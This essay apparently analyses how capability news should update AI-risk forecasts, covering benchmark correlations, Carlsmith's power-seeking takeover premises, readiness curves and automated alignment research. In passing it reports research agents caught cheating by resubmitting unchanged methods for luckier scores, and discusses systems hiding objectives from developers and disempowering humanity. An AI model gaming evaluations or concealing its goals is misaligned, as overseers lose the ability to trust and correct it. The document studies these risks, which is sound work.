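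The 0.73 is probably too high to use in the correlation rule, because much of it reflects release dates. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost anything, so almost any two tests will be highly correlated in a sample that spans those years. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, and adds that some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. Forecasters already expect newer models to be better, so only departures from the expected trend surprise them.

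Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the variance of scores on each of two tests has 10 parts: 6 from release date, 1 from general jumps above or below the trend, and 3 specific to the test. The tests share the first two sources, or 7 parts of the 10, so their scores have a correlation of 0.7 across all models. A forecaster who knows the trend has already accounted for the 6 parts from release date. The tests share only 1 of the remaining 4, so the correlation between surprises is 0.25. A 2-unit surprise on one test should therefore move the forecast for the other by 0.5 units, not the 1.4 that the 0.7 correlation would imply.

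Real forecasters fall between these figures, because nobody knows the future trend exactly. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of every capability will be wrong in the same direction. This shared error grows with the length of the forecast, but it can be small over one year. In the 2025 forecasting survey described earlier, AI beat the forecast on Cybench and fell short of it on SWE-bench Verified, although both benchmarks involve code.

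Benchmarks also leave out much of what risk models are about. In a wet-laboratory trial covered in a later section, high test scores did not carry over to practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on the organisation's own work tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

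### Task lengths across domains

Trends over time avoid some of these problems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the best models' 50% time horizon on nine existing benchmarks. Where only overall scores were public, METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so individual estimates are noisy.

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

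A long horizon in one domain does not imply a long one in another, though most of the growth rates are similar. Closing a 50-fold gap takes a little under two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months. A forecaster who expects faster growth everywhere because of a mathematics result should also move their dates for computer use earlier, but computer use would still lag mathematics by about two years.

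METR's data end in mid-2025, and OSWorld was the only computer-use benchmark in its main comparison that relied on images of the screen. METR also suspected that people build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen, which would leave slow domains underrepresented. Nursing and management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that these benchmarks mostly omit. This matters for forecasts of full automation because the date of full automation depends on the last skills that AI acquires.

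### From mathematics to AI research

In 2026 AI progressed fast enough in mathematics to change some people's forecasts for AI research. The clearest example is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

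Patel's argument relies on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. Answers in mathematics can be checked, so developers can train a model on a huge number of problems with reliable feedback, and the model can try many approaches to a new problem and discard those that fail. AI research also has many well-defined problems, such as whether a new training recipe produces a better model for the same computing power. In Patel's view, much of the progress in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. He cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did.

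The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof, but that there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without those abilities. He adds that mathematicians mostly value conjectures for the theories they lead to, while AI companies mainly care whether a method works. Working through a long list of narrow questions is therefore worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

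The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively with little computation, but testing a training method takes scarce computing power, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Patel also had direct evidence about AI research, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A forecaster who has already updated on that finding should update much less on the mathematics results, because better models explain both.

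*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of Patel's argument. It gave models eight research problems, such as selecting training data, and measured how well each model designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate AI system wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Models and human experts each had 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

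The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and their tasks were deliberately easy to check, with quick feedback.

Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of autonomous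 work. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance.

Some AI safety research can be checked quickly, and Anthropic has built AI agents to do that kind of research. Each agent works on one fault in a model's behaviour. It proposes a fix, trains the model for about 30 minutes and tries to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. Whether a fix works is measured by those scores rather than by anyone's judgment.

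TASTE is a noisy test. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which could hide a real link with general capability. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only preferences that researchers held confidently and pairs with a wide gap in scores.

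But other fields show a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models propose research from the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched what the same fields published in 2026 much less well than human researchers' own ideas did, though a good idea that nobody pursued would also count as a miss.

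A forecaster can allow for the split by treating AI research as two abilities. Suppose they gave a 5% chance each to AI mastering checkable experiments and to AI mastering the choice of research directions by some date. If the correlations with mathematics are 0.8 and 0.3, a 2-unit surprise in mathematics raises these chances to 47% and 14%. If full automation of AI research needs both abilities, its probability can't exceed 14%, however strong the evidence about experiments. Patel's forecast makes sense if companies can get most of the way to full automation by mastering experiments alone. TasteVal's evidence supports him on short, well-defined problems, but there is no comparable evidence yet on choosing the direction of a research programme.

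The researcher Ege Erdil expects advanced AI to arrive later than Daniel Kokotajlo does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He still expects progress to continue, and predicts that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

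Full automation is also a more demanding milestone than the one Patel forecasts. It requires AI to do every kind of work, so the last skill AI acquires determines the date, and a surprise in mathematics is weak evidence about when that will happen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He expects automated research to supply those abilities. Someone who doubts this can accept all the mathematical results and still have a median forecast near Erdil's.

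### Uneven capability and the sign of its effect

AI researchers call capability "jagged" when a system far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Whether uneven capability is reassuring depends on how many abilities a catastrophe needs. Suppose three abilities are relevant, each has a 50% chance of reaching a dangerous level by some date, and every pair has the same correlation. A lower correlation means more uneven capability.

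| Correlation | All three reach the level | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Unevenness across abilities lowers the risk of an AI takeover if a takeover requires hacking, persuasion and long-term planning together, but raises it by the same number of percentage points if any one superhuman ability is enough. Hacking is the ability most likely to be dangerous alone. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke through a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. For biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The two sets of tests are too different to give a correlation,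 but an estimate of biological risk should start from the biology result.

A weakness that lowers a model's average capability can still raise the probability of harm if the missing ability would have made the model safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He calls high intelligence with low wisdom a "nightmare combination" at a time when companies are close to automating AI research.

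Unevenness may also be temporary. An AI system that is superhuman only at AI research could help to build successors without its weaknesses, so that one ability could eventually lead to a catastrophe that requires many. This would happen fastest in Epoch AI's deep world, where one improvement raises all capabilities. In the contingent world, the system would still need data and computing power for each missing skill, and some of that data, such as laboratory results, takes time to collect.

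## Which premises of a published risk argument move

An early result can change a forecaster's beliefs about the pace of AI and about other capabilities without changing their estimate of catastrophe much. The size of that last change depends on which steps of the risk model the result affects. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good argument to test this on. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for every step and explained most of them.

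In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joe Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy most of the value its future could have had. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

### What bears on each premise

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand what they could do by gaining power over people. His six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true, are roughly these:

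1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
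6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

An early capability bears directly on premise 1, but often on only part of it. An Olympiad medal is evidence of advanced capability, though in a subject that gives nobody much power. An AI agent that works alone for days on a software project is also evidence about planning. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that in January 2025 his main reason for doubting the risk was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. A medal would not have addressed that doubt, because a system can prove a very hard theorem without settling whether AI will pursue objectives of its own. Gowers has since started to study the risk seriously, but he describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

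For premise 2, the method behind a result matters more than the date. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the valuable work without any of them being a planning agent. If AlphaProof, Google's specialised prover, had been the only system to win gold in 2025, that would have been a reason to lower the probability of premise 2 while raising that of premise 1. The success of general language models gave much less reason to lower the probability of premise 2.

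Premise 3 depends on AI systems' objectives, and a test of ability reveals almost nothing about those. Capability can still affect the premise indirectly. If a capability arrives early, there is less time for safety research, and if a system is very useful, its developers are tempted to deploy it despite their doubts. Greater ability might also make misalignment worse. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an experiment in which designers gave AI agents a flawed goal, and the more capable agents departed further from what the designers wanted, sometimes abruptly. Hadshar calls such signs tentative. One of the six existential risk researchers she interviewed agreed that the details of current systems' capabilities were not very important to their view.

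Carlsmith had three main reasons under premise 4 to expect that systems would not do a trillion dollars of damage. He expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings, misaligned systems to have limited abilities and time horizons, and companies to try hard to avoid such expensive mistakes. Evidence that AI can carry out long projects weakens only the second reason. Premise 5 depends more on how fast capabilities rise, because a rapid rise gives people less time to notice and correct failures.

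No capability result bears on premise 6. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mostly a question about values.

### The ceiling on a timing update

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Suppose an early result persuades someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers to raise premise 1 from 65% to 85%, and they leave the rest alone:

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 6.7%

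Becoming certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the total to 7.9%, the highest it could go from news about timing alone. This maximum is always the old total divided by the old probability of the timing premise. That probability was 0.65, so a timing surprise alone can multiply the risk by at most 1/0.65, or about 1.54.

Anyone who moves from 5.1% to more than 7.9% has therefore changed a later premise, and should say which one. Carlsmith's revision to more than 10% must have involved such a change, but his note gives no new numbers for the individual premises. Even with premise 1 at 100%, reaching 10% would require something like raising premise 3 from 40% to 51%. With premise 1 at 85%, premise 3 would have to rise to 60%.

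Some current estimates are further above the ceiling. The estimate reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) is for extinction, a narrower outcome than disempowerment, within the next decade, a much shorter period than Carlsmith's. Gowers mentions that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. For Carlsmith's argument to give 30%, even if APS systems were certain, premises 3 and 5 would both have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Justifying that would take more than news of fast AI progress. It would take reasons to think that alignment is harder, and that people are worse at stopping a failure, than Carlsmith thought in 2021.

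Logarithms make the bookkeeping easier here too:

change in log risk = sum of the changes in the logs of the premises

Raising the timing premise from 65% to 85% adds 0.27 to the natural log of the overall probability, and raising it to 100% adds 0.43. Moving the overall estimate from 5.1% to 10% takes 0.67, so at least 0.24 has to come from the later premises. Someone who writes down these contributions after each piece of news can see whether they have counted any of them twice.

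A timing surprise could change the estimate more if the deadline were earlier than 2070, as in the earlier example of 2040 and 2100. It can add less when premise 1 is already close to certain. A forecaster who has raised premise 1 to 95% after the results of 2026 would, by becoming certain of it, raise their risk estimate by only about a twentieth of its value.

The changes are also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Carlsmith reported that his central figure varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. With deliberately low or high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. The whole range from 5.1% to 7.9% falls within the narrower of these. The changes are still worth calculating, because a change in one premise has the same proportional effect on the estimate whatever the values of the others.

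### Whose estimate a timing surprise can move

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to rate the same six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares their medians with his own numbers. For each premise, the table also shows how many times larger the total would be if that premise became certain, which is the most it could raise the total.

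| Premise | Carlsmith | Largest multiple | Superforecasters | Largest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | 65% | 1.5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 1.25 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.5 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 1.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 2.5 | 5% | 20 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Product | 5.1% | | 0.2% | |

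The superforecasters were more convinced than Carlsmith that APS systems are coming, that people will want to build them and that they will be hard to align. Their combined probability was 42% for these first three premises, twice his, but only 0.5% for the last three, about a fiftieth of his.

A timing surprise can therefore hardly change their estimate. They directly estimated a 1% chance that all six premises are true, and certainty about timing would raise that to 1.25% if the rest stayed fixed. Evidence about premise 5 could change it, but that evidence would have to come from an incident, such as an AI system doing serious damage and proving hard to contain, rather than from a benchmark score.

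An estimate has the most room to rise when the person making it thinks powerful AI is unlikely but very dangerous. Someone who gives premise 1, the timing premise, only 10% and the remaining premises a combined 50% gets a total of 5%, almost the same as Carlsmith's. Certainty about premise 1 would raise Carlsmith's total to 7.9% and this person's to 50%. The total alone is therefore not enough to work out how a surprise should change it.

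How much a surprise can change the estimate also depends on how the milestone is defined. In separate questions, the same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% risk, which would rise to 6% if AGI by 2070 became certain. A surprise about AGI could therefore multiply the estimate by up to 2.5, compared with up to 1.25 for a surprise about APS systems. Carlsmith notes that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

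He lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written reviews had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions this distant. But he accepted that he had to lower it at least a little, because higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his view.

### Evidence that would shift a 10% estimate

In late 2025 Scott Alexander wrote that removing a 10% chance of human extinction would be worth enduring another 25 to 50 years of ordinary human problems. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, asked him which verifiable developments, such as model capabilities or incidents, would shift that probability over the next 18 months. Alexander answered with a list, adding that most of the updates would be small because he did not expect much danger in that period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on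 AI, gave a longer answer. Most of what the two writers named fits somewhere in Carlsmith's argument.

| Step | Alexander | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Timing (premise 1) | METR's time horizons growing faster than exponentially; early signs of AI improving itself; evidence on what limits such improvement | The METR trend; returns to scaling; funding |
| Alignment difficulty (premise 3) | Misbehaviour in less contrived tests; cheating on tasks; unreadable reasoning; progress in understanding how models work | Progress on alignment; whether the companies' approaches could work |
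| Willingness to take risks (premises 3 and 4) | China racing to catch up instead of following | Which companies lead; commercial and political pressure |
| Correction (premises 4 and 5) | Governments and industry taking the risk seriously | Quality of policy and institutions; international cooperation; resilience to biological and cyber attacks |

Alexander lists about ten pieces of evidence that would change his mind. Only two are mainly about how fast AI improves, although Krishnan's question mentioned model capabilities first. Most are about how models behave and how people respond to them.

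Mowshowitz separated the timing of superintelligence from the risk if someone builds it. He put that risk at 60% to 90%. His median date for AI advanced enough to make the world "crazy" was about 2031, with very wide uncertainty. He expected to update most on timelines, because evidence about them arrives constantly. He wrote that a stall in progress would not strictly change the risk if superintelligence is built, though it would make the question moot.

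The higher that conditional risk is, the more news about timing matters. If a result adds 10 percentage points to the chance of superintelligence by some date, and nothing else changes, Mowshowitz's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from it rises by 6 to 9 points, while the estimate of someone who puts the conditional risk at 10% rises by 1 point.

However, Mowshowitz did not treat the two questions as entirely separate. When he summarised what would change the conditional risk, he put timelines first. He also said he would worry less if AI's abilities were more uneven, and more if AI were particularly good at coding and AI research. So a surprise in AI research could raise both numbers, while one in an unrelated skill might raise neither. He also thought that systems' behaviour before they reach human level is a poor guide to what comes after, which limits how much any result from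 the next 18 months could reassure or alarm him.

In Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the date AGI arrives has almost no direct effect on the risk estimate. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His 20% risk is the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity, whenever those AIs arrive, so AGI coming five years early would not by itself change it. Timing could still affect the risk indirectly, through safety work. He thinks the risk differs by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with years to work and a mediocre one rushed by its company. An early arrival would therefore raise the risk substantially if it turned the first situation into the second.

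### Dates that moved and a median that did not

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, give a rough indication of how experts changed their forecasts when AI progress surprised them. The group surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, using mostly the same questions. The median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. AI Impacts found shifts of one to five decades, depending on how it asked about human-level performance.

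Researchers' estimates of extinction risk barely changed. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Traders commenting on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on the next survey, put the 2023 median at 5% as well, and one said the mean had fallen from about 14% to 9%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) found that a majority gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, as in 2022, on four different questions.

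The researchers' answers may be consistent with each other, because the question about extremely bad outcomes had them assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, which fixes the timing premise at 100%. Another question, whose wording *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was about the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Without a deadline, moving the expected date of human-level AI from 2060 to 2047 should have little direct effect on the answer. A version limited to the next 100 years might have shown a timing effect, but it was new in 2023 and has no earlier figure to compare.

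The steady median is what we would expect from Carlsmith's arithmetic if respondents changed their minds about dates but not about the later premises. We would also expect it if many people write 5% whenever they mean "small but not negligible". In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (2025), Katja Grace, who led the surveys, reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of advanced AI also had a median of 5%. As she argues, this shows that people worried about AI risk were not inflating the result, but it also makes it harder to believe that the 5% came from weighing separate premises. Many answers could have changed without moving the median if a large share of respondents answered exactly 5%.

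The samples also differed, with 738 respondents from two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six publication venues in 2023. The shift in dates is so large that this difference probably doesn't explain all of it, but it could easily have hidden a small change in the extinction estimates.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described its results as coming soon. Manifold's market was still unresolved pending those results in March 2026. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that a newer survey found more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could adopt that policy view because of shorter timelines without raising their estimate of the risk.

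### Objections to multiplying premises

Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's describe a common error called the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so the more premises an argument has, the lower the product. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even if the extra four come from splitting the same argument into smaller steps.

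Carlsmith responded by restating his argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each premise describes things going well. He conceded that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep the numbers consistent. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that refusing to split a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things would have to happen.

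The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This doesn't necessarily show the fallacy, because multiplying medians can produce such a gap without any bias. Suppose three people rate two premises at 10% and 90%, at 90% and 10%, and at 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the individual products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

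The number of premises affects the total risk more than it affects how much a timing surprise can change that risk. The ceiling is 7% in Carlsmith's three-premise version and 7.9% in the six-premise version. If reluctance to give high probabilities has made the estimates for all the later premises too low, the true total and ceiling are both higher, but a timing update still can't multiply the risk by more than 1.54.

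Catastrophe can also happen by other routes, which is a more serious problem for the ceiling. Carlsmith agrees, and calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, so an early result in hacking could raise the overall danger from AI without changing any of his six numbers. Someone who goes above the ceiling for that reason needs to name the new route and give it its own probability.

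Dependence between the steps is harder to handle, because people may estimate a late premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Alexander faced a related problem. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development. Multiplying his 20% risk by the remaining 60% would give 12%, but he did not lower his estimate that far, because he thought that a pause was more likely in worlds that were already safer and that much of its effect would be to postpone the danger.

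The same problem affects the timing calculation. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty covers every arrival date up to 2070, and he based it partly on the idea that "50 years is a long time to make progress". A result that makes arrival in the 2030s much more likely shortens the expected time for that progress. If premise 1 (timing) rises from 65% to 85% and premise 3 (alignment difficulty) rises only from 40% to 50%, the overall risk estimate becomes 8.4%, which is higher than it would be if premise 1 alone rose to 100%.

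## How less time and more warning change the later steps

An AI capability that arrives early leaves people less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. It can also help them prepare, by revealing a danger while it is still small or by giving them a better tool. In the last example, the increase in the alignment-difficulty premise from 40% to 50% accounted only for lost time. To estimate the net effect, a forecaster has to judge how much a year of preparation reduces the risk, and how much of the warning and help they had already expected.

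### The readiness curve

Safeguards include methods for aligning AI systems, laws, and defences against attack, and all of them take time. A readiness curve gives the chance that they are ready when dangerous AI arrives, depending on how many years people have had. It is probably S-shaped, because the first few years achieve little on their own and extra years add little once the work is nearly done. A simple version is:

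chance ready = 1 / (1 + e^(−(years available − 8) / 2))

Both numbers are invented. At eight years the chance is 50%, and the 2 sets how gradual the curve is. Suppose an early result persuades three forecasters that there are three fewer years than they thought.

| Years available | Chance ready | Chance not ready | Not ready, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, now 13 | 98%, now 92% | 1.8%, now 7.6% | 4.2 |
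| 10, now 7 | 73%, now 38% | 27%, now 62% | 2.3 |
| 4, now 1 | 12%, now 3% | 88%, now 97% | 1.1 |

Losing years raises the middle forecaster's probability by the most percentage points. But in a risk model that multiplies probabilities, the risk estimate grows by the multiple in the last column, which is largest for the forecaster who thought there was plenty of time. That forecaster's risk estimate quadruples but is still small. The forecaster who expected only four years already thought people would be unprepared, so losing time hardly changes their estimate.

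The steepness of the curve matters as much as the position on it, and nobody has measured the steepness. On this curve, someone who gives a 60% chance of readiness would cut it to 50% after losing about ten months. If the 2 were an 8, the same cut would take a loss of more than three years. The curve might also level off well below 100%, if more time wouldn't solve some problems or if people would waste it.

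### What the forecaster already expected

Before an event, a forecaster's risk estimate is an average of what they would believe if it happened and if it didn't, weighted by the chance of each. If the event is a public reaction that lowers the risk, seeing it happen should change their estimate by this much:

fall in risk = chance they gave to no reaction × difference the reaction makes

If a serious government response would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, someone who had thought the response 20% likely should lower their risk estimate by 8 points when it happens, while someone who had thought it 90% likely should lower theirs by 1 point. Likewise, a forecaster who was nearly sure that AI would speed up AI research should raise their estimate only slightly when it does.

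### AI that speeds up AI development

The best evidence that the time available is shrinking is METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) If progress is now twice as fast, systems that were ten years away are five years away, and the chance of readiness on the invented curve falls from 73% to 18%. At 1.3 times the old pace it falls to 46%, and at 3 times to 9%.

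These figures assume that the new pace continues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now, and a one-off improvement would remove fewer years than the calculation implies.

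The calculation also assumes that safety work continues at its old speed. If AI doubled the speed of safety work too, five calendar years would contain ten years' worth, and the chance of readiness would return to 73%. At 1.5 times the old speed, the chance would be 44%. So the risk depends on how much safety work speeds up relative to AI development. Some safety work is easier to speed up than the rest. AI can run experiments overnight, but legislatures still have to pass laws and companies still have to replace old equipment.

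How surprising the assessment was depends on what the reader already expected. Mowshowitz reports that it moved many people towards shorter timelines, but he describes its main finding as "what has been obviously happening", so he had little to revise. The AI Futures Project had much more to revise, because its model had assigned a very low probability to such a large speed-up.

The assessment also gave a warning while the danger was still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a kind of commitment that a later section covers. Secrecy limits how much such a warning can achieve. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information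 that could speed up other developers, so publishing the evidence most likely to convince outsiders of the danger may also increase that danger.

### AI that does safety research

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2023 to have AI do much of the work of aligning AI. Anyone who found the plan credible has been counting on such help for years, and should change their estimate of risk only if the help is better, worse or earlier than they expected.

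*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, using the Anthropic agents mentioned earlier. Five agents at a time worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or obeying a harmful request in disguise. They shared their results and built on each other's code. For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

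For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

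The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they caught agents cheating, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a luckier score.

A more important limit is that all these failures already had benchmarks. The alignment-difficulty premise also covers failures that nobody knows how to measure, such as a system hiding its objectives from its developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-run research on such problems could look compelling yet contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align.

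Automated research can make safeguards more likely to be ready and still raise the risk, if it gives developers false confidence. Suppose safeguards have a 40% chance of being ready and, if they aren't ready, developers notice and hold back half the time. The chance that they deploy an unsafe system is 60% × 50%, or 30%. Now suppose automated research raises the chance of readiness to 50%, but its polished results mean developers notice a failure only 20% of the time. The chance of unsafe deployment rises to 50% × 80%, or 40%.

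Defence against hacking has less of this problem, because engineers can usually check whether they have fixed a flaw, but it has a deadline. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter as describing a "defenders' window" in which AI could help to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. A forecaster who raises the estimated frequency of attacks because of a new model should also estimate how many flaws defenders will fix with it first.

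### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. The findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

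Some of this was foreseeable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already replacing its older algorithms, so AI could test the replacements before everyone depended on them.

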